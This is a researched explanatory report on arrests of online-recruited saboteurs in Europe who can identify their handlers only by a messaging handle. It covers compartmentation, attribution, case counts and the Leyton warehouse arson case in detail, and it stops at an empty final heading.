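# Arrests of remotely recruited operatives who know only an online handle

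## What a dead-end arrest is

A dead-end arrest is one after which neither the detainee's testimony nor their devices identify anyone higher in the operation. Since 2023, police in Britain, Poland, the Baltic states, Scandinavia and other parts of Europe have arrested people who set fires, planted explosives, watched military sites or tried to kill for money, on instructions sent through a messaging app. Many were amateurs who had never met the person instructing them and could identify only an account. Researchers often call them disposable agents, meaning untrained people hired for one or a few tasks, whose arrest does the organiser little harm.

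Press coverage uses words like "agent" and "recruiter" loosely, so this report uses the following terms. The *recruit* carries out the task, or part of it. The *handler* gives the recruit tasks and arranges payment. The *handle* is the username or display name on the handler's account, and is often all the recruit ever sees. The *client* is the state, gang or other party for whose benefit the handler orders the task, and may be several levels above the handler. An *intermediary* (a "cut-out" to intelligence services) stands between the client and the recruit so that neither can identify the other.

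The chain of intermediaries can be long. *Russia's Crime Terror Nexus*, a 2025 report by the think tank GLOBSEC and the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, describes a Russian assignment that went through at least five intermediaries before it reached a heavily indebted 21-year-old who knew nothing of its wider purpose. That figure comes from court records, so investigators in that case eventually traced the chain well beyond the 21-year-old.

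### What an account hides

Russian espionage in Europe used to be the work of diplomats, undercover officers and clandestine agents, according to *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026). An agent who worked for such an officer had usually met the officer in person. After an arrest, the agent could describe the officer's face or pick it out from photographs, list the places where they had met, explain how they arranged the next meeting, and sometimes name a colleague. Counterintelligence officers could then investigate those people and places. Even if the officer had used a false name, they could look for the border crossing made under that name and the place where the officer had stayed.

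When recruitment, tasking and payment all happen online, the recruit has no face or meeting place to describe, and the only point of contact is an account that the handler can abandon. That leaves investigators with the text of the messages, the times they were sent and perhaps a payment. Handlers want recruits to know this little so that they have less to reveal if they are arrested.

Some recruits know their contact personally and can give police a real name. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), an update to the 2025 report, describes a common pattern in which Ukrainian refugees from the occupied territories were approached by someone they had known before the war, who had stayed behind and now worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. A German named Dieter S., who planned attacks on NATO bases and railways, had kept in touch with his former commander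 in a pro-Russian militia.

Messaging apps help conceal a handler's identity, for ordinary privacy reasons. Urbancik explains in *Putin's secret terror in Germany* that opening a Telegram account requires a phone number, but the public sees only a username. According to Telegram's help page, users can find each other by searching for a username, without knowing the phone number. Signal, another messaging app, hides the number by default from anyone who has not already saved it. A recruit can therefore exchange messages with a handler for months and learn only a name that the handler made up.

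Police who unlock the recruit's phone see at most what the recruit saw, and may see less, because either party to a one-to-one Telegram chat can delete messages for both. Telegram still has the account's phone number, though. The security firm Bitdefender points out that the company holds account data that other users cannot see. Investigators may or may not be able to get that data from Telegram, but the recruit cannot give it to them.

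### Four questions to ask of an arrest

An arrest can be a dead end in one direction but lead investigators some way in another. Four questions show how far it leads in each.

| Question | An answer that counts | An answer that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the handler? | A legal name, or a face or number that leads to one | A handle, a nickname, an accent |
| Where is the handler? | A place that evidence independent of the handler supports | The handler's own account of it |
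| Who is the client? | Evidence that ties the order to a particular service, gang or person | The recruit's belief, or the handler's claim |
| Who else took part? | People whom police can find | More handles in a group chat |

An arrest is a dead end if the recruit's testimony and devices do not identify the handler, the client, or anyone between them. Learning only the handler's city is a borderline result, because it narrows the search but identifies nobody.

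Unlike the other questions, the one about other participants concerns people beside or below the recruit in the chain. *Upward knowledge* is what a recruit knows about those who gave the orders, *sideways knowledge* is about fellow recruits, and *downward knowledge* is about people the recruit hired in turn. Dylan Earl, who led the group behind a warehouse fire in Leyton, east London, in March 2024, had the Russian paramilitary organisation Wagner above him on Telegram and the arsonists below him.

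Operatives often know their accomplices. Roughly 90 percent of the people in ICCT's data acted with at least one other person, often in a larger group. An arrest can therefore lead police to accomplices, which may stop the next attack, even if the handler's identity, the handler's whereabouts and the client all remain unknown.

Identifying someone does not guarantee their arrest, either. In September 2025, police in Serbia arrested 11 people whom French authorities link to provocations in and around Paris, including pigs' heads left outside mosques. A twelfth Serb, who had reportedly trained them in person, was still at large when ICCT wrote.

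A recruit's testimony is least reliable about who the client is. Daly writes in *Russia's Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks*, an article on the 2025 report for the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, that more than half of the 131 perpetrators then on record knew exactly who they were working for. A large minority therefore did not, and even those who "knew" may only have believed what a handler wrote, which can be false. In one case that ICCT describes, a first attempt to burn a house failed, and Russian handlers then offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group, pretending that people of colour lived in the house. Anyone who took that offer could have sincerely named the wrong client. Attribution, which means establishing which person or organisation is behind an account or an act, therefore needs evidence beyond what the recruit believes.

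A dead-end arrest may also produce leads later, for example if the same handle turns up on another recruit's phone or an accomplice decides to talk. ICCT added 41 incidents to its list in February 2026, and 29 of them were older cases that its researchers had not been able to include before: 20 from 2024, eight from early 2025 and one from 2023. ICCT says this is mainly because many incidents become public only when an investigation ends or new evidence makes a confident attribution possible.

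A suspected organiser is sometimes arrested soon after the first suspects. Headlines accompanying The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) report that Germany had detained two suspects by 13 October 2026 over an arson attack on a Starlink satellite ground station near Warsaw. Turkey then detained 85 alleged gang members, and by 4 November German police had arrested a Turkish man on suspicion of organising the attack. The sequence alone does not show that the first two suspects led investigators to him.

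### How many cases there are

ICCT and GLOBSEC keep a public count of the Russian part of this activity, which reached 151 known cases between February 2022 and February 2026, with 172 people identified. About 95 percent of those people had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence. Operatives of the Russian services appear in one case, and people with ties to such services in nine more. Poland had the most incidents (31), followed by France (20), Lithuania and Germany (15 each), the United Kingdom (12) and Estonia (11). Of the 172 people, 44 had a criminal record and 11 were under 18. About half did not live in the country they attacked, but travelled in for the job and left.

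According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026), ICCT and GLOBSEC list an incident only if a completed investigation or other available evidence lets them attribute it to Moscow "confidently". The 2025 report also left out drones in NATO airspace and damage to cables under the Baltic Sea. Of the 110 incidents then known, it classed 89 as carried out and 21 as foiled by the authorities. The number of foiled plots could be much higher, according to the report, because security services keep some of them secret.

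Under this rule, if police arrest an arsonist, find only a handle, and nothing else connects the fire to Russia, the case never enters the data. The count therefore cannot be used to measure how often arrests lead no further than the account, and it probably misses many of the most complete dead ends. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, while ICCT counts 15 confirmed German cases over four years. Some of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, or may not have been sabotage at all. ICCT says attribution remains difficult because the authorities rarely identify the perpetrators.

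The 95 percent figure also needs care because it covers only the people investigators identified. Amateurs who film their own crimes are presumably easier to catch than trained officers, so the true share of officers could be higher. Still, Cole (2026), in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*, cites estimates from the risk consultancy Dragonfly that also suggest officers now play a small part. By Dragonfly's count, Russian officers carried out 64 percent of incidents before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024. Dragonfly attributes the drop to European governments expelling around half of the Russian intelligence officers who worked under diplomatic cover, which pushed Moscow towards local proxies. Such a large drop is hard to explain by differences in detection alone.

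The ICCT totals also include only 172 people for 151 cases, barely more than one each, which is odd if nine in ten perpetrators acted with others. Groups that struck several times explain part of this. Unidentified people probably explain much of the rest, though ICCT does not draw that inference.

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, recorded 141 incidents in three waves of Russian activity between November 2024 and September 2026, almost as many as ICCT has for the whole period since the invasion. The two use different rules, so their figures can't be added together, and neither is a correction of the other. The Insider reports from the same IISS paper that sabotage linked to Russian intelligence rose 16 percent in the year to September 2026. Arson attacks went from seven to 14, and incidents with explosive devices from four to 11. The IISS describes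 by far the largest group of participants as unskilled proxies recruited in bulk, often online, some of whom may not know what is in the packages they carry.

### Denials, and what counts as established

Russia denies all of this. Cole reports that its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected European accusations of hybrid war in September 2026, and Sahuquillo records the same general denial from Moscow. Such a denial is little evidence about any particular fire or parcel, but Russia can easily maintain it when the recruits in custody can provide only a username. It therefore matters who is making a claim about the client and whether anyone has tested it.

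A court finding is the strongest grade, because a judge or jury reaches it after the defence has had a chance to challenge the evidence or the defendant has admitted the offence. In February 2026, for example, an Estonian court sentenced Anatoly Privalov, a resident of the border city of Narva, to six and a half years for spying for Russia. But a court decides questions about the handler only as far as the offence requires, so it can convict someone of arson without deciding who paid for it. The handler is rarely in court to dispute the evidence, and the defendant may have reasons to exaggerate or understate the handler's part.

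A prosecutor's allegation is a claim the state thinks it can prove but has not yet proved. The Moscow Times reports that prosecutors charged at least 20 people in Lithuania and Poland with terrorism-related offences over parcels that caught fire at DHL warehouses in 2024. Prosecutors can drop or change charges, and courts can throw them out. Police statements during an investigation are even more provisional, and people easily repeat them as fact. For example, The Moscow Times writes that investigators allege that Russian intelligence recruited three Ukrainians to attack Poland's railways in November 2025, while ICCT states as fact in its list of incidents that three Ukrainians blew up the track.

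An intelligence assessment is a service's judgement, often based on intercepts or informants that it will not disclose. It may be correct and rest on better information than any evidence presented at trial, but outsiders cannot check it and defence lawyers cannot cross-examine its sources. The statement by Taavi Narits, deputy head of Estonia's Internal Security Service, that Russian services recruit collaborators at the border is an assessment of this kind. Journalists' findings vary more. Some come with documents or data that readers can inspect, while others are based on what unnamed officials believe. For example, the Washington Post cited current and former CIA officials in reporting that the 2024 parcels may have been trial runs for devices on cargo flights to North America.

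Most cases mix these grades. A court may have convicted the recruit, while prosecutors have only accused an intermediary who has left the country, and an intelligence service may be the only source for which government was behind them both. Outsiders tend to have less evidence they can test at each step from the recruit to the government.

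## Compartmentation: how remote recruitment limits what a recruit can know

Several people may stand between a government and the person who sets a fire for it, and each person in the chain may know only those they deal with directly. Intelligence services call this compartmentation, which means arranging an operation so that each participant knows only what their task requires. The practice is much older than messaging apps, but hiring strangers online makes it far easier.

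### The layers

A full Russian chain has six layers, with the client at the top, though a given case may lack some of them. Sam Greene describes the official end of the chain in the introduction to *War Without End*, a study by Soldatov and Borogan (2025) for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. Orders run from the Kremlin through the Security Council and the Presidential Administration to the heads of the GRU, the FSB (the domestic security service) and the SVR (foreign intelligence), and from them to outside helpers. The officials at the top don't need to know who will carry out an arson attack.

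An intelligence officer works below the client and turns a general aim into particular operations. The Guardian's investigation *‘These people are disposable’* (2025), based on thousands of pages of British and Polish court documents, found that these officers never need to leave Russian territory. A recruit therefore won't meet one by accident, and European police are unlikely to arrest one.

The next person in the chain is a coordinator, who works for the service as a contractor, recruits people for the jobs, and passes down instructions and money. Former Wagner employees have done this work, and gang brokers in Scandinavia play a similar role. Police can sometimes identify a coordinator, as they did in the case of the 2024 parcels.

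The recruit sees only a recruiting account. *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* (2024), published by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, describes how reporters from several countries tested one such account that year, called "Privet Bot" ("Hi Bot" in Russian). Advertisements for the account had appeared at least eight times in a year on Grey Zone, a Wagner-linked Telegram channel with 550,000 subscribers. A reporter answered as "Valeri Ivanov", an invented 26-year-old Estonian. Automatic menus asked for his language and country, and then what appeared to be a real person took over.

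That person wanted Ivanov's name, date and place of birth, whereabouts, military experience, criminal past and proof of identity. In return, Ivanov learned that pay started at $10,000 a mission and that NATO equipment was the preferred target. The recruiter stayed anonymous. If Ivanov had been real, police who arrested him would have got a list of prices and targets, and the name Privet Bot. When OCCRP published, nobody had linked the account to a particular attack, but officials from four security agencies said the chat closely resembled cases they had seen.

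The recruit is the fifth layer, and the people the recruit hires are the sixth. Those people can know much less than the recruit does, as Dylan Earl's case shows. Earl knew he was dealing with Wagner. According to the British investigation, as reported by Sahuquillo, the three young men who set the Leyton fire did not know they were working for Russia.

One person can fill two layers, for example a former Wagner recruiter who both plans the jobs and types the messages. Layers can also be missing, as when a GRU employee writes directly to an old acquaintance. But each extra layer makes it much harder for police to work upwards. Suppose they have a one-in-ten chance of getting from any participant to the next one up. That is their chance of reaching an officer who deals directly with the recruit, but with two intermediaries in between it falls to 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a thousand. The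 real odds are unknown and surely differ from link to link, and a bank transfer or an intercepted call can let investigators skip a layer.

### Expulsions, and work for Wagner's recruiters

Russia had used proxies before 2022, but then lost many of the officers who could have met agents in person. According to MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022), European countries had expelled more than 600 Russian officials that year, over 400 of whom MI5 judged to be spies. Britain had also refused more than 100 diplomatic visa applications on national security grounds since expelling 23 Russian spies in 2018, to stop Moscow sending replacements. By October 2024 McCallum, the head of MI5, put the European total at more than 750, "a great majority" of them spies, according to BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5*. He said Russian state actors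 had turned to proxies as a result.

Riehle, in *Book Review Russia At War*, makes the same argument about the GRU, that losing embassy posts forced it to find other ways to run operations and that the timing of the rise in sabotage is no coincidence. The timing fits loosely. *Russia's Shadow War Against the West*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, counts four times as many Russian attacks in Europe in 2023 as in 2022, and nearly three times as many in 2024 as in 2023. Most of this almost twelvefold rise came after the big wave of expulsions.

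A shortage of officers can explain why Moscow hired amateurs, but it can't by itself explain why Moscow wanted so many more attacks. Soldatov and Borogan write that after the failures of early 2022, the Kremlin protected its intelligence services from a purge, gave them more money and legal authority, and told them to widen the fight beyond Ukraine, using cut-outs, commercial fronts and criminal intermediaries. The services therefore had more work in Europe at a time when they had fewer officers there.

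Wagner's founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in a plane crash in August 2023, two months after leading a failed mutiny, and the Russian Defence Ministry absorbed the group's domestic forces. In *FT: Wagner Group recruiters shift focus to organised sabotage in Europe*, written for the news site Ukrainska Pravda, Kostina and Mazurenko (2026) summarise a February 2026 Financial Times report on some of Wagner's recruiters. They used to persuade young men in rural Russia to fight in Ukraine, but were now looking for Europeans short of money who would commit violence on NATO territory. The jobs ranged from burning politicians' cars and warehouses holding aid for Ukraine to posing as Nazi propagandists. One Western intelligence official said the GRU "is using the talent it has got available to it".

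In the same account, a European official said the GRU typically keeps at least two layers of cut-outs between itself and the agents it recruits because "they want some degree of deniability always". Wagner suited the role of cut-out because its people had worked with the GRU for years. Wagner's people and former staff of Prigozhin's "troll factory", both mentioned in The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe*, also knew how to write for the people they wanted to hire. The FSB, by contrast, generally relied on criminal networks and diaspora communities, which the officials considered less effective for mass recruitment.

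Only an unnamed official gives the figure of two, though it is consistent with the longer chain that GLOBSEC and ICCT took from court records. An official at a German security agency also told OCCRP that long chains of middlemen make it hard to tell who is behind a recruitment, and that all three Russian services could run one.

### How far one arrest leads

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by the average number of people each patient infects, and arrests can be described the same way. Let R be the average number of further arrests that each arrest leads to. One arrest then leads to R more on average, those lead to R × R more, and so on. If R is below 1, the arrests eventually stop, after an average total of 1/(1 − R), counting the first. That total is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, each round of arrests tends to be bigger than the last, and the arrests continue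 until police run out of people to find.

The three examples below use invented probabilities to show how much R depends on who knows whom.

Suppose five people who know each other carry out attacks together, and each arrest gives police a 50% chance of finding each of the other members. The first arrest then leads on average to 4 × 0.5 = 2 more, so R, the average number of further arrests per arrest, starts at 2. If it leads to exactly two, two members are still free, and each has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of escaping the separate leads from the two new detainees. Police can expect 1.5 further arrests in the next round, which brings the expected total to 4.5 out of five. R falls to 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 in that round, but only because few members are left to find.

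**A hub account with isolated recruits.** One operator runs an account and hires 20 people who have never heard of each other. A detainee cannot name another recruit and gives police a one-in-ten chance of finding the operator, so R is 0.1. If police do arrest the operator and find half of the other 19 recruits through the operator's records, they make 9.5 more arrests. The total is therefore one arrest nine times in ten, and 11 or 12 arrests once in ten. The average is about two, which describes neither outcome. The number of arrests depends almost entirely on whether anyone can identify the person behind the handle.

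A recruit takes a job from the same kind of account and brings in three friends. The recruit knows their names and where they live, and police have an 80 percent chance of finding each one. Arresting the recruit leads on average to 2.4 more arrests, but the chance of reaching the account's operator is still 10 percent. If police catch one of the friends first, they have an 80 percent chance of finding the recruit, and so an 8 percent chance (0.8 × 0.1) of reaching the operator through the recruit. Because friends are easy to trace, the extra layer barely protects the operator and gives police more people to arrest.

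Few of the people in ICCT's data acted alone, so most real cases look more like the cell or the group of friends than like a hub with isolated recruits. In such cases R may be well above 1 sideways and downwards but close to zero upwards, a difference that a single R hides. Police could then arrest a whole group and still have only an online handle for the person directing it.

The model treats every arrest as equal, though arresting one coordinator helps an investigation more than arresting ten arsonists. Because it counts only arrests, an officer in Moscow whom police identify but cannot reach adds nothing to R, even though police now know who gave the order. Chance can also end a trail with an R of 2 at the first arrest, if that detainee says nothing. The hub example gives each recruit's arrest a one-in-ten chance of leading to the operator. If those chances were independent, there would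 be an 88 percent chance that at least one of 20 arrests led to the operator, but they would not be independent if all 20 phones held only the same handle.

The biggest omission is that handlers can replace arrested recruits. A trail can end because police have caught everyone, or because they have caught one person and learned nothing, which leaves the handler free to hire again. If a handler recruits ten people a month and police arrest six, the network grows no matter how thoroughly police question those six.

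### Is the ignorance deliberate?

A recruit's ignorance may be the result of careful planning. The European official's description of a rule requiring at least two layers suggests this, because intermediaries cost money and slow things down, and a service would have little reason to insist on them except to hide itself. Soldatov and Borogan describe proxies as capabilities that the services can "task and discard". ICCT adds that sending people in from another country arguably makes capture less likely and so makes involvement easier to deny.

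Most of a recruit's ignorance follows from how they were hired. Anyone who answers an advertisement on Telegram will know only an account, whether or not a planner in Moscow has thought about compartmentation. *Playing with fire*, an investigation by the European Broadcasting Union, quotes the Lithuanian foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, on the appeal of "cheaper agents without multi-year training". If planners hire online to save money and time, the recruit's ignorance is a by-product. Even a long chain of intermediaries could arise without a plan, if each one keeps part of the fee and passes the work to somebody cheaper.

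The two explanations predict different behaviour towards the recruit's companions. A service that wanted its recruits to know little would keep them apart, so that one arrest could not lead to another. But when the person behind Privet Bot heard that Ivanov was alone, they replied that it was "too bad", because a group could do more. ICCT found that friends were crucial in recruiting the youngest perpetrators.

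In an attempted arson in Lithuania in September 2024, a GRU network sent one pair of men to burn equipment at a company making military goods for Ukraine, then a different pair, and also a Cuban to inspect the damage, according to ICCT. Using separate people for each job limits what any of them can reveal. But the network also included a Colombian intermediary in Spain, and ICCT links the perpetrators to a wider group of Colombians involved in sabotage elsewhere in Europe, so investigators who found one part of the network had connections to follow.

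It is also unclear how much the client cares about exposure. Greene argues that Russia has no developed theory of what counts as success in this kind of operation, and that "practice leads doctrine". Soldatov and Borogan write that the services' own people learned from medals, promotions and propaganda to see exposure or arrest abroad as proof of service. They also suggest that ambiguity and intimidation can replace deniability where secrecy is no longer possible. This is hard to reconcile with an official's claim that the GRU always wants deniability, unless it wants only enough to deny involvement in public while everyone suspects it anyway.

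The evidence best fits a mixture of deliberate and unplanned compartmentation. The layers nearest the intelligence service look deliberate. The recruit's ignorance of the handler suits the service but is mostly a by-product of hiring strangers online, and nobody seems to work hard at keeping recruits ignorant of one another. This matters to investigators because unplanned compartmentation is less reliable. A handler who has never planned for arrests may use one account for many recruits or send a friend to help. After the British recruitments of late 2023, European agencies did gradually map a wider network of Wagner's hired operatives.

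### What amateurs cost the client

Indrek Kannik, director of Estonia's International Centre for Defence and Security, calls the mass recruitment of saboteurs on social media "trash fishing". He told OCCRP, without giving a figure, that it has a very low success rate, "but the resource costs are also minimal". His description applies mainly to recruitment, where a handler may write to a great many people to find one who will act, and less to how often the attacks succeed.

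Officials told the Financial Times that the authorities had prevented more attacks than had succeeded, but the first ICCT and GLOBSEC count listed 89 successful attacks and 21 foiled ones. These accounts could both be true if security services had kept at least 69 more foiled plots secret and the researchers had missed no successful attacks. That is possible, but the officials have an obvious interest in appearing to have foiled most attacks.

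There is less dispute that the work is often poor. In Lithuania, the second pair of men travelled from Spain and failed to set the equipment alight. The Moscow Times, citing the BBC, reported that Dylan Earl's handlers cut his £9,000 fee for the Leyton fire because he went ahead without waiting for their final confirmation. A handler who has only a chat window can dock a recruit's pay afterwards, but has less reason to expect the recruit to wait than an officer who has trained an agent for years.

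Distance also creates evidence, because a handler who can't see the job done needs some proof of it. The men in Leyton filmed the blaze, and the video ended up with Earl. A handler also can't easily tell who is applying. Privet Bot's operator asked for identity papers, accepted a fake scan, and went on to discuss arson and murder with a journalist, who could just as easily have been a police officer.

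Recruits may also talk to the police or to each other. Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, said in September 2024 that criminals "do stuff for cash" and are neither reliable nor particularly professional, and that "we are able to roll them up pretty effectively". McCallum likewise said that using proxies had made Russian operations less professional and easier to disrupt. Both men have led services whose job is to catch these people. Their claim can be true even when arrests lead no further, since police can arrest a group of arsonists without reaching the handler.

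The client may not mind losing recruits. Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance, says in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even failed or low-impact attacks create fear, drain security resources and test how governments respond. Marta Tuul, a spokeswoman for Estonia's security service, similarly told OCCRP that it is enough if people panic and doubt that the state is working. Greene is more cautious, warning that exposure can also compromise networks, harden defences and bring legal and financial trouble. The client may accept a few arrests in return for a car fire that frightens a town, but losing a network that took months to build is more serious.

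Handlers keep some of their recruits. *Russia's "Disposable" Agents*, Shields's analysis for the intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, cites a study by Bart Schuurman of Leiden University in which nearly 40 percent of the agents had taken part in more than one operation. Mark Galeotti, a specialist on Russian security, told Shields that Moscow means to reuse such people and build up their skills for more ambitious work. ICCT describes a similar pattern in pay, with small sums for simple tasks at first and larger ones for arson or explosives later. A recruit who stays becomes more competent, but also exchanges more messages with the handler, receives more payments and has more time to notice things, so the client finds it hard to have agents who are both skilled and ignorant.

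## What a recruit's phone gave up: the Leyton warehouse arson

Dylan Earl joined a Wagner channel on Telegram nearly ten months before police arrested him. He was still exchanging messages with his handler on the day of the arrest, so he had time to learn about him. Police extracted 56 gigabytes of data from Earl's phone, and by August 2024 they had arrested the four men below him in the chain, but they found only two usernames above him.

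The Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks* of 24 October 2025 contain the fullest account of the case. Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb delivered them after Earl and one accomplice had admitted the arson and a jury had convicted three other men of it.

### From a Telegram channel to a fire

Earl was 19, lived with his parents in Leicestershire, worked for his father and dealt cocaine. On 23 June 2023 he joined "AP WAGNER CHAT", a Russian-language channel with 47 other members that carried pro-Russian propaganda. The judge found that he was quickly in contact with two handles, Privet Bot and Lucky Strike, and that the offer of money for "missions" tempted him. In one message he wrote that he could be "the best spy you have ever seen", according to the BBC's *Dealer waged 'sustained terror campaign' for Russia in UK*. The BBC's *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in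 London* reports that the handler told him to watch *The Americans*, a television drama about Cold War spies, and treat it as a manual.

It is unclear what Earl did for Wagner between that summer and the following March. Edwards writes in the CNN report *Drug dealer who organized Russia-linked arson attack in UK jailed* that Earl had his first target within days of contacting Privet Bot, which is hard to square with the judge's dates. He had the target by 17 March 2024, because part of its postcode reached Ashton Evans, a small-time dealer in south Wales who bought cocaine from him, three days before the fire. On 16 March Privet Bot had asked Earl, a cocaine dealer living in his parents' house, whether he could get into bank accounts holding money for Ukraine or get hold of frozen Russian funds.

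The target was two warehouse units on the Cromwell Industrial Estate in Leyton. The two businesses there, Oddisey and Meest UK, sent lorries to Ukraine once or twice a week, each carrying at least 1,500 parcels, including Starlink satellite equipment. The site was also a base for humanitarian aid.

Earl seems to have put the team together on the day of the arson. On 20 March he offered the job to Jake Reeves, an online contact in Croydon who worked at Gatwick airport. Reeves passed it to Nii Mensah, a friend from college, who then dealt with Earl directly. Mensah planned to use three men and a car. He invited Jakeem Rose, who lived near him, and Ugnius Asmena, who was effectively homeless. Asmena brought a driver he knew through his mother.

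They bought petrol on the way. Some time after 11.30 pm, Rose splashed it around the outside of the building and lit it while Mensah filmed and streamed the video to Earl. A lorry driver who had been in his cab beside the warehouse tried to put the fire out. It took eight fire engines and 60 firefighters to control it. The nearest flats were five metres from the wall, but nobody was hurt. The damage came to about £1.3 million, including nearly £200,000 in losses to the businesses themselves.

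### The disputed fee

Twenty minutes after the fire started, Mensah messaged Earl that both units were alight and soon began asking for his money. He and Reeves were still asking weeks later.

The accounts of what the men were promised and paid are inconsistent. The BBC says Earl's £9,000 fee was cut because he went ahead without approval. The judge gives a slightly different reason, that the clumsiness of the attack displeased Earl's principals, who "apparently refused to pay the full fee promised". Privet Bot's later instructions fit the BBC's version better, because they required Earl to get proper approval for the next fire and to give the place and time in advance. Earl told a psychiatrist that he had received €5,000 in cryptocurrency, a little under half of £9,000. Reeves told a probation officer that he was to get £8,000, but that Earl then said there would be no pay because the job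 was not up to Wagner's standards. Mensah said that Reeves had offered him £20,000, but the judge saw no evidence that he received it.

Two of the men say they expected £28,000 between them from an organiser who was himself due £9,000. Earl and Reeves may have promised money they never had, or there may have been a separate budget for the others. The recruits' figures may also be wrong, since they all come from what convicted men told professionals preparing reports for the sentencing. Earl's phone held a screenshot of a £58,425 cryptocurrency balance, but he was dealing cocaine wholesale at the time, so the money cannot be assumed to have come from Wagner.

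### The investigation, arrest by arrest

Local officers in Waltham Forest handled the fire at first. Ten days later somebody set fire to another Meest warehouse, in Madrid, and when the Metropolitan Police learned of it, its Counter Terrorism Command took over, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed*. The first sign that Leyton was more than a local crime was therefore that the same company's warehouses had burned in two countries, and police knew this before they had arrested anyone.

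Detectives started with plenty of physical evidence. The Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation* lists CCTV of the men climbing a wall and lighting the petrol, and traffic cameras and phone analysis that tied them to a car registered to the driver. Rose had also dropped a large knife with his DNA on it. Mensah mentioned the knife in a message to Reeves, referring to Rose by his nickname, L9. The BBC's *Three men found guilty of Wagner-linked arson attack in London* quotes the message: "L9 left his Rambo at the scene".

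None of that evidence shows Earl, who was about 100 miles away. Police have said only that identifying the people involved led them to suspect he had planned the arson. Officers arrested him on 10 April, three weeks after the fire, in the car park of a DIY store in Hinckley. He was the first person they arrested, so no accomplice in custody could have named him. The link probably came from phone records, though no public source confirms this.

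Police could use his phone in making the later arrests. It contained 5,702 instant messages, 51,528 images and 3,629 videos, with some of the content in Russian. His Telegram messages showed that Reeves was the first person he had recruited for the fire and that Reeves had brought in Mensah. Police arrested Reeves on 18 April, Mensah a day later and Evans on 22 May. They did not arrest Rose and Asmena until 1 August, more than three months after arresting the friend who had recruited them, and none of the official accounts explains the delay.

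Questioning seems to have added little. Mensah made no comment. Evans said he had only been stringing Earl along to get a refund for poor-quality cocaine, but the jury convicted him of failing to report what he knew about a later plot.

| Person | Part | Arrested in 2024 | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl | Took the job from Wagner and organised the attack | 10 April | 17 years in custody, 6 on licence |
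| Jake Reeves | Recruited Mensah | 18 April | 12 years in custody, 1 on licence |
| Nii Mensah | Recruited Rose and Asmena, filmed the fire | 19 April | 9 years in custody, 1 on licence |
| Ashton Evans | Discussed the next attack with Earl | 22 May | 9 years in custody, 1 on licence |
| Jakeem Rose | Lit the fire | 1 August | 8 years 10 months in custody, 1 year on licence |
| Ugnius Asmena | Found the driver, stayed in the car | 1 August | 7 years in custody, 1 on licence |

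The terms for Earl and Evans include time for drug offences, and Rose's includes ten months for the knife. The jury acquitted both the driver, Paul English, and Dmitrijus Paulauskas, a friend of Reeves whom prosecutors had accused of knowing about the plans and keeping quiet.

### Down, sideways and forward

Police found everyone below Earl who is known to have taken part in the Leyton fire. The group was only partly compartmented. Earl's barrister said that he never left his bedroom and never met the people he recruited, but only the link between Earl and Reeves was purely online. From Reeves downwards, each man recruited someone he knew, and the arsonists knew each other even though they did not know about the client. Reeves did not shield Earl from the men at the scene, because Mensah dealt with Earl directly. The judge accepted that Reeves, Mensah, Rose and Asmena did not know at the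 time why the warehouse was a target, but she still treated their offence as connected to terrorism.

Little is known about some of Earl's other contacts. The judge describes careful video reconnaissance of two addresses in Mayfair but does not name the person who filmed it. A man in Slovakia discussed burning a warehouse in the Czech Republic, and Earl quoted £35,000 for the job. Someone calling himself Huncho 0tf offered to sell military information and said he had served in the British army for six years. Reuters' *Ringleader behind 'Russian-inspired' UK arson discussed kidnapping Revolut founder, court told* (2025) calls him a serving soldier, but the judge says only that he "stated he was" one.

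No one has said publicly that Earl's phone led to other recruits of the same handler. Whoever lit the Madrid fire is the obvious candidate. A British counter-terrorism officer quoted by the prosecutor thought the choice of target "strongly suggests" a link with Leyton, but the judge did not say who lit the fire. Earl knew about the Czech target because his handler wanted him to find people for it. He could therefore tell police about a planned attack abroad without knowing anyone else who worked for Privet Bot.

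The most useful evidence on Earl's phone concerned plans that had not yet been carried out. After Leyton, his Wagner contacts pointed him to two Mayfair businesses, the restaurant Hide and the wine shop Hedonism. Both are owned by Evgeny Chichvarkin, a Russian exile who criticises Vladimir Putin and the war. According to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Group convicted after Russian-ordered arson attack in London*, messages on the phone showed that the reconnaissance was complete and that Earl was discussing explosives. He had also proposed kidnapping Chichvarkin so that he could be "exiled to Russia to face prison".

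Earl had been looking for people to attack the restaurant and the shop. He agreed a price of £25,000 with Evans, and Reeves asked Mensah whether he knew anyone who would cause an explosion for £20,000 to £30,000. By then Reeves knew that the work was for Wagner. There are 14 flats above the restaurant and 20 above the shop. Earl and Evans both wrote that they didn't want anyone hurt, but Earl accepted that there was "always a risk". The judge thought the plans were unsophisticated but "very likely" to have gone ahead if police had not arrested Earl.

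On the day Earl was arrested, Lucky Strike also suggested kidnapping Nikolay Storonsky, the billionaire co-founder of the finance app Revolut, to make him transfer money. The handler attached Storonsky's Wikipedia entry. Earl replied that a billionaire would have a lot of security, but that he would look into it.

### Upward: two handles

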